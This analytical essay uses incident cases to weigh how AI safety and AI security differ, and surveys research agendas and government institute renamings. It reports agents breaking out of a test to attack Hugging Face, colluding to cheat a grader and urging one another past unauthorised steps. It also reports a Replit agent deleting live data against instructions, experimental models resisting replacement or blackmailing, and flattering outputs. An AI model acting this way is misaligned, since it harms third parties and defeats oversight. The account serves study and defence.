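**EchoLeak** was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and files. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, researchers at Aim Labs found that an attacker could make the assistant leak private data by sending one email, even if nobody clicked on anything. They told Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May. Microsoft said nobody had used it against real customers, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

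In 2025, Replit's coding agent, which writes and runs software for users, disobeyed its instructions and deleted a production database (the live data that a working product depends on), though no attacker had told it to. The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* that METR, a research organisation, has recorded 44 cases in which leading companies' agents defied their users' wishes, escaped from tests or falsified their results.

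**The Hugging Face break-in** happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them as agents on isolated computers, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No human had directed them to do any of this. According to a longer technical report by OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing servers, reached some internal data and downloaded four private collections of code.

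Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), researchers from METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had test questions that were impossible to solve in the permitted way, and were looking for a way to fool the program that would mark their answers. They believed the program would check how they had reached each answer. It did not, so the break-in could not have raised their scores.

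| Case | Intent test | Direction test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong medical advice | **Safety.** Nobody wanted the patient to come to harm. | **Safety.** The chatbot harmed someone outside it. |
| Jailbreak | **Security.** The user set out to defeat the refusals. | **Both.** The user damages a safeguard inside the system, but the victim is often a third party. |
| EchoLeak | **Security.** Only somebody who wanted the data would send such an email. | **Mostly security.** Outside text takes control of the assistant, though the files belong to its users. |
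| Stolen weights | **Security.** Theft is deliberate. | **Security.** The developer loses part of its system. |
| Replit | **Safety.** There was no attacker. | **Depends on the boundary.** It is safety if the database is outside the system, and security if it is inside. |
| Hugging Face | **Unclear.** No person intended the break-in, but the agents pursued it. | **Depends on the company.** OpenAI's system harmed others, while an outsider harmed Hugging Face's. |

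Wrong advice and stolen weights are easy under both tests, and EchoLeak nearly so. The other three cases are difficult for different reasons.

### Whose intention counts?

Users who jailbreak a system do not always intend harm. Suppose a poisoner, a crime novelist and a bored teenager all send the hospital's chatbot the same jailbreak. Only the poisoner wants to hurt anyone, but all three exploit the same weakness, and the supplier would fix it the same way in each case. Qi and colleagues recognise this grey area and mention people who give a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun, as some of the users who corrupted Microsoft's Tay may have done.

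One could reply that the relevant intention is to defeat a safeguard, whatever the reason. All three users then count as attackers, but a poisoner who asks a plain question and gets a plain answer doesn't, because there was no safeguard to defeat. A planned murder would therefore fall under safety and a teenager's prank under security. This is a reasonable way to divide up repair work, since the poisoner's question calls for better refusals and the prank for refusals that are harder to bypass, but it is a strange way to decide which incident is more serious.

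The only people known to have used the EchoLeak flaw were researchers who wanted Microsoft to fix it, so it counts as a security matter because an attacker might have exploited it. If the intent test includes possible attackers, very little remains for safety, because an attacker could exploit almost any fault. Lin and colleagues give the example of a predictable bias in a model, which is a safety flaw until somebody exploits it to spread disinformation.

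The Hugging Face case is harder still because it is unclear whether the AI agents that carried out the attack count as attackers with intent. Early accounts made the agents sound almost innocent. Fortune (2026) suggested in July that they may not have considered their work cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But a month later Wijk and colleagues, who had access to much more of the agents' written reasoning, found that agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task or unethical and then joined it because they thought it would help the group, though a few refused.

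The researchers could not question the main model, and there was so much material that they relied on AI agents for much of the analysis, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI removed some details from their report before publication. But the researchers quote enough of the reasoning to show that at least some of the agents they were investigating identified the activity as unauthorised before carrying on.

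The difficulty arises whether or not a model can have intentions in the full human sense. The agents chose targets, divided up the work and kept trying when something failed. In those respects they behaved like the adversaries that security engineers plan for. But the adversaries in Lin and colleagues' definition are all people: hackers, criminals, governments and dishonest insiders. If only people can be adversaries, the largest break-in by AI agents so far was an accident. Counting agents as adversaries too would make much alignment research part of security, including work on systems that pursue goals nobody gave them.

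Even when the intent behind an intrusion can be established, defenders may not know it when they have to respond. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and said it had gone to the police, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI announced its involvement five days later, and Hugging Face's chief executive then said he believed there had been no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. By then Hugging Face had already locked the agents out, which required knowing how they were getting in but not why.

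### Where does the system end?

The direction test avoids questions about anyone's state of mind, but it requires a boundary between the system and the world. In the Replit case, the boundary could go in two places. If the system is only the agent, the database was part of the outside world, because it belonged to the product the agent was helping to build. But the customer may have thought of the agent, the program and the data as a single system that had damaged itself.

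The boundary also depends on whose system is in question. For Hugging Face, the break-in was a security incident. For OpenAI it was a safety incident, because its models had harmed somebody else. But the agents also broke into OpenAI's own research computers, and by 19 July they had administrator control over a group of them. There, OpenAI both owned the intruder and was its victim, so its staff had to deal with a safety problem and a security problem.

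In a jailbreak, the attacker is a user the system is meant to serve, and the victim is often someone who has never used it. The poisoner's target has no account with the hospital's supplier and no way to protect himself from its chatbot. The supplier therefore has to defend an outsider against a user, whereas security engineers usually defend a system's owner and users against outsiders.

Qi and colleagues suggest protecting the refusal itself. Critics of jailbreak research had objected that the bomb-making instructions people got from jailbroken models were too naive to be of practical use. Qi and colleagues reply that a broken safeguard is a security failure even if the resulting harm is moderate, and that studying such failures now will better prepare people for more capable models. This was a sensible bet in 2024, since models have become much more capable. But this view also counts tricking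 a chatbot into writing a rude limerick as breaking a safeguard, so a researcher can report a serious security failure without knowing whether anyone could come to harm.

They also describe how a security failure can lead to a safety failure. An attacker compromises part of a system, and the system then behaves in a way that hurts people. Suppose a thief copies a model's weights, removes its tendency to refuse and sells access to the poisoner. The theft harms the developer, and the poisoning harms someone else. The direction test works well on each of these events but badly on the incident as a whole, which is a good reason to apply it to each step separately. One team can then ask how the thief got in while another asks what a malicious user can do with the model.

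### Different fields, one plan

Qi and colleagues argue that safety and security developed as separate disciplines with different objectives, threat models and methods, and that anyone managing the risks of AI needs both. They don't claim that either the direction test or the intent test will sort every case. The direction test is about objectives, and the intent test is roughly about threat models, since safety researchers have mostly studied faults that nobody provokes, while security researchers have mostly studied attackers.

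The difference in methods is easiest to see in the mathematics. Developers who want fewer accidents usually adjust a model's weights, *w*, to make its average loss as small as possible on the inputs, *x*, that they expect:

choose w to minimise: average of loss(w, x)

Developers who are worried about an attacker assume that somebody will replace each input with the most damaging version available:

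choose w to minimise: average of [largest loss(w, x′) over every x′ the attacker could use instead of x]

These goals can favour different products. Suppose the hospital is comparing two filters for dangerous questions. Filter A misses 1% of the dangerous questions that people ordinarily ask, but it always misses one odd phrasing. Filter B misses 3% of them, but no phrasing gets past it more than 5% of the time. Filter A is better if nobody is trying to get round the filter, but Filter B is better against someone who has found the odd phrasing.

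For the same reason, Qi and colleagues argue that a safety measure should not be dismissed just because an attacker can defeat it. They cite work on image recognition in which a defence that attackers had defeated still helped a model cope with ordinary distortions. Similarly, refusal training can prevent many harmful answers to ordinary users even though jailbreaks exist. It is a mistake to test refusal training against one kind of threat and then rely on it for the other.

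Watermarks show how that mistake can get into law. A developer can hide a signal in AI-generated text so that software can recognise the text later. This helps readers when nobody tries to remove the signal. But a determined person can rewrite the text until the signal disappears, and Qi and colleagues think that reliable detection against such a person may be impossible in theory. They warn that politicians expect the rules they write for honest users to stop dishonest users too.

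They also found signs that developers were neglecting security. A 2023 report on one of Meta's language models used the word "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, and none of those five referred to attacks on AI. This is weak evidence, because a developer may discuss attacks under the heading of safety or cover security in another document. Their evidence from medicine is stronger, because it shows that a duty to make devices safe had not been enough to make manufacturers think about security. American rules already required makers of medical devices to manage risks to patients, but in 2014 the Food and Drug Administration had to issue separate guidance telling them to consider hackers, and in 2022 Congress passed a law requiring them to do so.

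### Why keep the distinction?

The medical example is the best argument for having separate words for safety and security, even if nobody can draw a perfect line between them. If a law, contract or job description mentions only safety, readers used to the narrower meaning may assume that attacks are someone else's responsibility. Naming both in the document gives someone the duty to think about each.

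Funders already divide the work this way. Qi and colleagues describe a National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems that explicitly excluded research on defending them against adversaries, while DARPA, the American military's research agency, funded such research under another programme. Researchers who know the difference can apply to the right programme, but a project on jailbreaks might look like security to the National Science Foundation and like safety to DARPA.

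The two kinds of work also require different expertise. In aviation, engineers inspect aircraft and write operating procedures to prevent accidents, while other people screen passengers and reinforce cockpit doors. Being good at estimating how often a part will wear out doesn't make someone good at guessing what a hijacker will try next. For the same reason, the hospital needs a red team as well as a test on nurses' ordinary questions.

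Safety and security also differ in how much secrecy they require. Nuclear engineers generally want to tell other countries about a safety improvement, since an accident anywhere is bad for everyone, but security information can reveal the weaknesses of their own plants. Qi and colleagues explain that American officials therefore found it easier to share safety technology, and that they had to define safety and security carefully when dealing with China and Russia, whose languages each use one word for both. Similarly, an AI supplier might publish the list of doses that its chatbot gets wrong but keep a working jailbreak secret until it has a fix.

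Intent may also affect who is liable. Under American law, a company that released a model with no safeguards could be liable for the resulting harm. If it had followed good practice and a user deliberately got round its safeguards, a court might decide that the user's act broke the causal link between the company and the harm. Qi and colleagues present this as a possibility rather than settled law. They also note that there is no agreed best practice for resisting such attacks, so a court would have little to compare the company's efforts with.

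The Hugging Face incident shows what can happen when people divide the work but don't combine the results. A monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to the agents' test and advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, the security team closed the weaknesses it had found and rebuilt the affected service, which incidentally erased the agents' messages to one another. OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found new ways to exchange messages and reach the internet.

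These were competent responses to a security problem, but OpenAI admits that it didn't understand at the time what the events meant for alignment. An internal team had seen an agent using the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the July response didn't know how significant this was. The security team treated the weaknesses as the problem, but the agents' persistent search for new ones was also part of it.

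OpenAI's remedy keeps the distinction but adds a procedure common to both fields. Its technical report has one chapter of lessons for security and another for alignment. The company is also writing clearer rules about which teams must respond to a warning and who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. They don't first have to agree on whether the problem is one of safety or security.

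### Does intent predict which defence works?

Lin and colleagues' main practical claim for the intent test is that it helps people choose the right tools. Researchers could check this by collecting many incidents and asking one group of experts to label each as an accident or an attack, without telling them how the incidents were fixed. A second group, who hadn't seen the labels, would work out which defences had stopped each problem or would have stopped it. If the labels usually predicted the defences, the distinction would be useful even if some cases were awkward. Otherwise, people would do better to sort incidents some other way.

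Researchers could start with METR's 44 incidents, but these are cases of agents acting against their users' wishes, and few are likely to involve an attacker. Researchers would need to add attacks from a collection such as ATLAS. They would also need cases where a defence failed, because they would learn little about what doesn't work from successful repairs alone.

The six cases are too few to settle the question, and half of them are here because they are difficult. They can still give a rough idea of what such a study might find:

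| Case | Label by intent | Defences likely to help |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong medical advice | Safety | Better training, and a person who checks the answer |
| Jailbreak | Security | Refusal training, tested by people who try to defeat it |
| EchoLeak | Security | Limits on what the assistant can read and where it can send data |
| Stolen weights | Security | Strict control over who can copy them |
| Replit | Safety | Backups, and no permission to delete live data without approval |
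| Hugging Face | Unclear | Isolation, monitoring, and training to stop when a task is impossible |

Intent predicts the defence well for wrong advice, stolen weights and the EchoLeak attack. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral) describes how the attack got past several defences, including a classifier that Microsoft had built to detect prompt injection. Willison (2025) had seen similar attacks on a dozen other products, and blames the combination of private data, text from untrustworthy sources and a way to send data out. A security engineer would remove any one of these, so that the defence doesn't depend on recognising every malicious email.

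The prediction fits the Replit case poorly. Nobody attacked the database, so by the intent test the remedy is better training or clearer instructions, but the agent already had instructions and didn't follow them. Denying it the power to delete live data would be more dependable. Security engineers call this *least privilege*, which means giving each person or program only the access it needs. They developed it partly to limit what an intruder can do, and it limits a careless agent just as well.

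Both kinds of defence seem to have been needed against the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI's later experiments support this. When it repeated the tests with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. OpenAI also estimates that its current program for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. These are the company's own figures, and it improved the monitoring program after it knew what to look for, so the program might do less well against something new.

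Some of the causes had nothing to do with attackers or defences against them. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Removing the impossible tasks, or rewarding agents for reporting them, would have taken away much of the reason to cheat. An engineer looking for hazards might have suggested either change without thinking about security.

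Other defences work the same way whatever the source of the trouble. One agent paused because it recognised that its next step would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead within six minutes, and it did. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. If that succeeds, it should also help against a criminal's hidden message, since the model can't see the sender's motives in either case.

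Whether the source of a problem adapts to the defence may be a better predictor than intent. X-rays don't blur in new ways when a hospital improves its software, so the hospital can measure the error rate and expect it to last. A thief looks for another way in, and the agents at OpenAI also found another way after the security team closed the old one, although no person had told them to. This may have been partly luck or habit, because OpenAI had trained some of them while the earlier message board was open, and they may have learned then to look for one. Even so, a defender would have been wrong to assume that the next failure would resemble the last.

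Sorting failures by whether their cause adapts to defences would usually give the same answer as sorting them by intent, because most things that adapt to defences have been people. It would put the Hugging Face agents with the attackers and leave the invented dose of morphine with the accidents. Researchers could also observe adaptation by changing a defence, running the test again and seeing whether the failures change in response.

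## Whether making language models safe amounts to AI safety

Suppose the hospital's supplier has trained its chatbot to refuse the poisoner's question, done well on a benchmark of 12,000 prompts and hired a red team to look for jailbreaks. It has done a good deal of LLM safety. People disagree about whether it has also done AI safety, and there are three main accounts of how the two are related:

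- LLM safety is the part of AI safety that concerns one kind of model, much as heart surgery is part of medicine.
- LLM safety is a product discipline that only overlaps with AI safety.
- LLM safety has in practice become what people mean by "AI safety".

The first account follows from the all-harms view, under which any work to reduce harm from chatbots counts as AI safety.

The catastrophe view leads more naturally to the second account. Stopping a chatbot from insulting its users does nothing to prevent extinction, and a theorist can study, without using a language model, why a machine might resist being switched off. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025), which reviews more than 900 papers, suggests that much of LLM safety is ordinary product work. It follows a model from data collection to commercial use and covers problems such as toxic training data and leaks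 of private information.

The engineering view also fits the second account, because a developer usually trains a model to refuse harmful requests before anyone has decided what the model will be used for. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) calls this kind of work "upstream". People who work upstream try to make general-purpose models safe or aligned with human values, while those who work "downstream" study how an AI system in a particular use could cause an accident.

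The third account is about how people use the words, so it could be true alongside either of the others.

### Has the field narrowed to language models?

The best evidence for the third account comes from research agendas. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and officials from 13 countries met in Singapore and agreed on an updated list of priorities, the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Its title refers to AI safety in general, but the document uses "AI systems" to mean general-purpose AI systems and explicitly excludes self-driving cars. It follows the scope of the *International AI Safety Report*, which also focuses on general-purpose AI.

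They divide the research into four areas. *Risk assessment* means finding out how likely and how severe a harm is. *Development* means specifying how a system should behave, building it, and checking that it meets the specification, all before release. *Control* means monitoring a system in use and stepping in when necessary. *Societal resilience* means preparing society to withstand failures and misuse. It became a separate area in 2026 because incidents kept happening despite efforts to prevent them.

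| Area | Work on language models and their agents | Work that goes wider |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Tests that a model can't recognise as tests | Checking whether a company acts on warnings |
| Development | Filtering dangerous text out of the pretraining data | Stopping image generators from making fake nudes |
| Control | Reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble | Building tools into chips that show who is running what |
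| Societal resilience | Giving agents identities so that people can trace their actions | Screening orders for synthetic DNA |

Language models dominate the agenda. The part on building systems has seven topics, including truthfulness, resistance to jailbreaks and the safety of agents, and all are at least partly about language models or agents that run on them. The broader items mostly deal with things that general-purpose AI has made easier, such as designing a pathogen. Very little of the agenda would help someone who makes software for reading X-rays.

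Published research has moved in the same direction. Silva and Oduro counted the safety papers at selected conferences and found 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. Over the six years of their study, the emphasis moved from understanding models towards attacking and constraining language models. Only 0.8% of the safety papers used evidence from deployed systems. But they put work on the reliability of narrow models in a separate category, so their count could not have shown that AI safety was mostly about such models. They chose this definition of safety because they think it is already the most common one in companies' safety frameworks.

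Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, who used a broader search, found a different field. When they mapped which terms occurred together in their 383 papers, four clusters emerged:

- the effects of AI on people and society, including trust and accountability
- safe reinforcement learning, such as keeping a robot within limits while it learns
- supervised learning, mostly sorting data into categories despite noise
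- attacks on neural networks and defences against them

None of these is specifically about language models. This is good evidence that "AI safety" had a wider meaning in academic research until recently, but the search ended in November 2023, just before the largest increase in Silva and Oduro's figures. The field may therefore have changed, although the two studies' different definitions must account for some of the contrast between them.

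The agendas don't present their subject as the whole of AI safety. The first edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), says that technical work on general-purpose AI is necessary but "not sufficient" for the overall safety of AI. The third account therefore describes how people use the term "AI safety" more than what they believe it means. People who would accept a broad definition often use the term for work on one kind of AI.

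### What this leaves out

Many AI systems that can hurt people are not general-purpose. Other groups work on their safety, often under other names:

- **Vehicles.** Car makers and transport regulators do most of this work. Britain has an Automated Vehicles Act, passed in 2024, and its Department for Transport has published safety principles for such vehicles.
- **Medical imaging.** Makers of medical devices have to satisfy regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration. Habli and other specialists in safety-critical systems also study AI in healthcare.
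- **Recommender systems**, which choose the next video or post that someone sees. Platforms usually leave their harms to "trust and safety" teams. Academics often study these harms as misinformation, which Silva and Oduro count as ethics.
- **Credit scoring.** Banks' risk managers and financial regulators deal with lending software. Researchers mostly treat unfair lending as an ethical problem, and Silva and Oduro's ethics papers include 883 on whether AI distributes things like loans and jobs fairly.

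The 2026 Consensus contains one possible reason for leaving out cars. It describes three properties that together make AI hard to control: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would have a lot of autonomy and intelligence but little generality, so people would be in almost no danger of losing control of the world to it. This is a good reason for researchers who worry about loss of control to study something else, but it doesn't make the car safe, since it could still run someone over.

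The boundary is also becoming harder to draw. *DriveSafe* (2026), which classifies the risks of driving assistants that use language models, mentions ChatGPT in many Volkswagens and Grok in Teslas. Suppose a driver asks such an assistant whether she can keep going with a red warning light on. An LLM safety team would check whether the answer is correct. A car engineer would also ask whether the conversation distracts her and whether the assistant can change any of the car's settings. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), an appraisal of language models in cars, cites both work on safety cases for cars and research on what happens inside a language model.

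According to The New Republic's *AI Scams Are the Point*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's book *AI Snake Oil* asks readers to imagine that "vehicle" were the only word for any means of transport, so that people arguing about safety or cost might be thinking of completely different machines. A report on "vehicle safety" that dealt only with aeroplanes would not tell a cyclist whether anyone was working on bicycles.

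### Is safety a property of a model?

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that making the model safe may be the wrong goal, even for language models, because one usually can't say whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it.

Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might say only that a project is due tomorrow and the details are attached. That text is harmless, and the harm is in the attachment, which the model never receives. A developer could prevent the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

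Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in disinformation. A propagandist can ask a model for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context afterwards, so even a model that never wrote a false sentence could help. They cite research which found that true but misleading posts increased reluctance to get vaccinated 50 times as much as false posts did.

They conclude that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model, where the attacker tries to use its output. Email scanners and lists of dangerous links work equally well whether a person or a model wrote the phishing email. Companies can also review accounts afterwards, which is easier than judging one request at a time because an account may have sent hundreds of messages and there may be a real attack to compare them with.

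They also want outsiders to lead red teaming, because a developer has a reason not to look very hard. If it found that its model was useful for hacking and had no way to prevent this, it would have to admit that it was releasing the model anyway.

Despite the broad title, the argument is mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor say it applies less strongly to bias, accidents and prompt injection. They accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are wrong in any context, so developers should train models to refuse to make them. They also think it makes sense to study models for the risk that people will rely on bad medical advice. Their argument therefore gives little reason not to test the hospital's chatbot for made-up doses.

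More recent developments weaken some of their examples. An agent that writes the email, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords has context that the chatbot in their example lacks. But a careful criminal can split the work into parts that each look innocent, a problem that the 2026 Consensus lists as unsolved.

Later evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor's biological example less well. In 2024 they wrote that information about pathogens was already on the internet, and that the hard parts were getting materials, growing cells and spreading the result. The 2026 Consensus reports that leading models have since outperformed experts with PhDs at helping to develop laboratory procedures in virology. This is closer to the practical help that Narayanan and Kapoor thought terrorists would need, though the test results don't show that a beginner could do the work with a model's help.

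Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, reaches a similar conclusion from the study of accidents. Following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, he distinguishes reliability, which a single component can have, from safety, which is a property of the whole system. Reliability isn't sufficient for safety, because a government can use very accurate facial recognition to persecute people. It isn't necessary either, because flying can be safe even though weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, since crews get new measurements and train for sudden changes. Like Habli, Dobbe considers the people who use the software and the instructions they follow, as well as the software itself.

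### Two hospitals with one model

A simple calculation shows how much the surroundings can matter. Suppose two hospitals rent the same model, and 1% of its answers are harmful. The first hospital shows nurses every answer. The second adds a filter that stops 95% of the harmful answers, and a pharmacist who stops half of the rest:

1% × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025%

Out of 100,000 answers, nurses at the first hospital see 1,000 harmful ones and nurses at the second see 25, a fortyfold difference. If the first hospital switched to a model that made half as many mistakes, its nurses would still see 500. A safety score for the model alone would be the same at both hospitals.

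The multiplication is correct only if the pharmacist stops half of the harmful answers *that get past the filter*. The hospital might instead have tested her on a sample of all harmful answers. Suppose 950 of 1,000 harmful answers contain obvious errors, such as ten times the normal dose, and the other 50 contain subtle ones, such as a normal dose that is too high for a patient with poor kidney function. The filter stops all the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones, so its success rate is 95%. The pharmacist, tested separately, catches 500 of the 1,000, all of them obvious errors. When the hospital uses both, she catches none of the 50 that reach her.

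The correct formula is

share that reaches nurses = share of answers that are harmful × share of those that the filter misses × share of *what the filter misses* that the pharmacist also misses

which here is 1% × 0.05 × 1 = 0.05%, twice the first estimate. The pharmacist has added nothing. A second filter trained on the same examples as the first could be equally useless, however well it did in a test of its own.

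The estimate could also be wrong for other reasons. Only about one in 2,000 of the answers that pass the filter is harmful, and it is hard to keep reading carefully when nearly every answer is fine. An attacker who finds a wording the filter doesn't recognise can use it every time, so the 95% no longer applies. The hospital would do better with a second layer that fails in different ways from the first, such as a program that checks each dose against the patient's records.

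### What a copied model takes with it

The fortyfold improvement comes from the second hospital's filter and pharmacist, not from the model. The strongest reason to care about the safety of the model itself is that, if the developer publishes the weights, anyone can run it without those safeguards and can retrain it to refuse less often.

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it, and that blanket statements ruling out either kind are unhelpful. When the weights are public, the developer loses most of the options outside the model. The 2026 Consensus estimates that models with public weights are only 3 to 12 months behind the best private ones, so capabilities that companies now keep behind filters may soon be available without them.

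Measures inside the model can have some effect even then. The Consensus cites an experiment in which researchers removed text about biological hazards from the pretraining data. The model was more than ten times as resistant to learning the material later as models that researchers had tried to make safe after pretraining. Attempts to make a finished model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge have been less effective, and a few hundred steps of further training can undo even the best of them. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) adds that erasing knowledge is likely to make models less useful.

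An agent inherits tendencies as well as knowledge from the language model it is built on. The same paper argues that agents have vulnerabilities similar to those of their underlying models. But according to the Consensus, an agent is often less likely to refuse a harmful request than the same model is in a chatbot. A company that turns a well-tested chatbot into an agent should therefore expect the chatbot's weaknesses to remain, and should not assume that its test scores still apply.

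Narayanan and Kapoor suggest judging a release by its *marginal risk*, which is the risk it adds to what people can already do with existing models and other technology. In 2024 they and their collaborators judged that open models added little risk in finding software vulnerabilities automatically, but substantial risk in making fake intimate images. The first judgement may be out of date. The Consensus reports that newer models have increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%, so a future open model with the same abilities could add much more risk than the open models of 2024 did.

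The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Morphine is a powerful drug anywhere, but whether a bottle of it is safe depends on how it is labelled and stored and who can get to it. Similarly, Habli and colleagues proposed that the developer check the model for dangerous behaviour and that whoever deploys it judge whether it is safe for that use.

### Evidence about more advanced systems

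People who hold the catastrophe view have another reason to study language models, since these are the closest things they have to the systems they fear. If future systems are improved versions of today's, some of what researchers learn now should carry over.

In experiments, some present models have tried to avoid being replaced, to copy themselves elsewhere or to blackmail someone, which shows that a system trained on text can act in these ways. The 2026 Consensus still concludes that current abilities are insufficient for a loss of control. The experimenters also often designed the situations to provoke such behaviour. The break-in at Hugging Face is better evidence in one respect, because nobody staged it, although OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards.

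Researchers learn more about future systems from failures than from successes. If a defence can't stop people from jailbreaking a fairly weak model, they have little reason to trust it with a stronger one. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* considers the main ways developers are extending language models, such as making them larger, letting them read longer inputs and turning them into agents. It finds that larger models are no more resistant to attack than smaller ones, and predicts that the failure to prevent misaligned behaviour will cause problems in future systems. That prediction is reasonable as long as developers keep extending the same kind of model, but less so if they switch to a different kind.

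A success is harder to interpret, because a more capable system might pass the same test for a different reason. When Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined a version of Claude 4.6, the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence of alignment. Tests can also miss how a model will behave in use even without the model recognizing that it is being tested. OpenAI's checks in April 2025 reportedly failed to detect that GPT-4o flattered users so much that it encouraged some of them in self-harm.

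Some safety methods also depend on features that later systems may not have. For example, developers can look for bad intentions in a model's reasoning only if the model writes it down honestly and in words that people understand. Training a model to make its reasoning look harmless may just teach it to hide the harmful parts.

Supervision is another example. Researchers can have a weak model supervise a stronger one today and measure how often the weak model is fooled, because people can still check the answers. They can also measure how the results change as the gap between the two models grows. But once the stronger system knows more than any person, nobody will be able to check its answers in the same way, so researchers would have to assume that the pattern continues.

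Theoretical work depends less on what future systems look like. For example, any system that tries to maximise a score would raise the problem of what score to give it for being switched off, whether or not it contains a language model. Silva and Oduro found only 37 papers on the theory of agents and alignment among their 2,182 safety papers. Most researchers in their study are therefore relying on future systems being similar to the language models they study now.

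## How governments use the terms, and whether a new name changes the work

Governments began testing the most capable language models in 2023 and called the work "AI safety". Since February 2025 they have removed "safety" from the names of four bodies that do or coordinate this work, and have renamed one of them twice.

| When | Old name | New name |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | UK AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute |
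| June 2025 | US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| December 2025 | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
| Spring 2026 | AI Safety Institute Consortium (US) | NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium |
| Autumn 2026 | CAISI | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |

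### The reasons they gave

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the first change at a security conference in Munich. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflects a focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle (2025) repeated this in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee.

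Kyle used "security" mostly to mean national security, so a criminal who gets a chatbot to write a convincing fraud letter would concern the institute even though he hasn't attacked the chatbot.

The American reasons were more political. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators, but that AI systems would remain secure by national security standards. Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, called this language somewhat contradictory and described the change as a shift from safety to "secure innovation".

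The international network's members said least about why they dropped the word "safety". The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the network's changing priorities and the pace of AI development. It also notes that members had exchanged knowledge about evaluation since the network began, so the new name describes work they were already doing. That work has continued, and the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* reports a later meeting in Seoul and a shared document on good practice.

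Still, the new name no longer gives a purpose, as "safety" did, because "measurement" is a method that can serve several purposes. For example, the same test of a model's skill at chemistry could help a government prevent a poisoning or help a company advertise.

### What the British institute dropped and kept

Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". In the same press release, the government announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Both statements can be true only if the institute was already doing little work on those topics.

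That has some support from Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, who said its focus had been on security from the start. But eWeek points out that the institute's stated goal at its launch in November 2023 was to explore all the risks of AI, including social harms. It also once listed systemic discrimination among the properties relevant to safety. The government therefore narrowed the institute's official purpose, even if few of its researchers had to change what they were doing.

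On the same day, it added a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, partly on how to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children. The institute would also assess risks with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

After the name change, the institute continued to work on the dangers that worry people who hold the catastrophe view. Ten days after the announcement, a minister told Parliament in a statement, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from malicious users. The institute's research agenda of May 2025 included alignment, control and autonomous systems, alongside cyberattacks, crime, and chemical and biological misuse. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which began as a fund of about £15 million for outside researchers to do some of the most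 characteristic research in AI safety.

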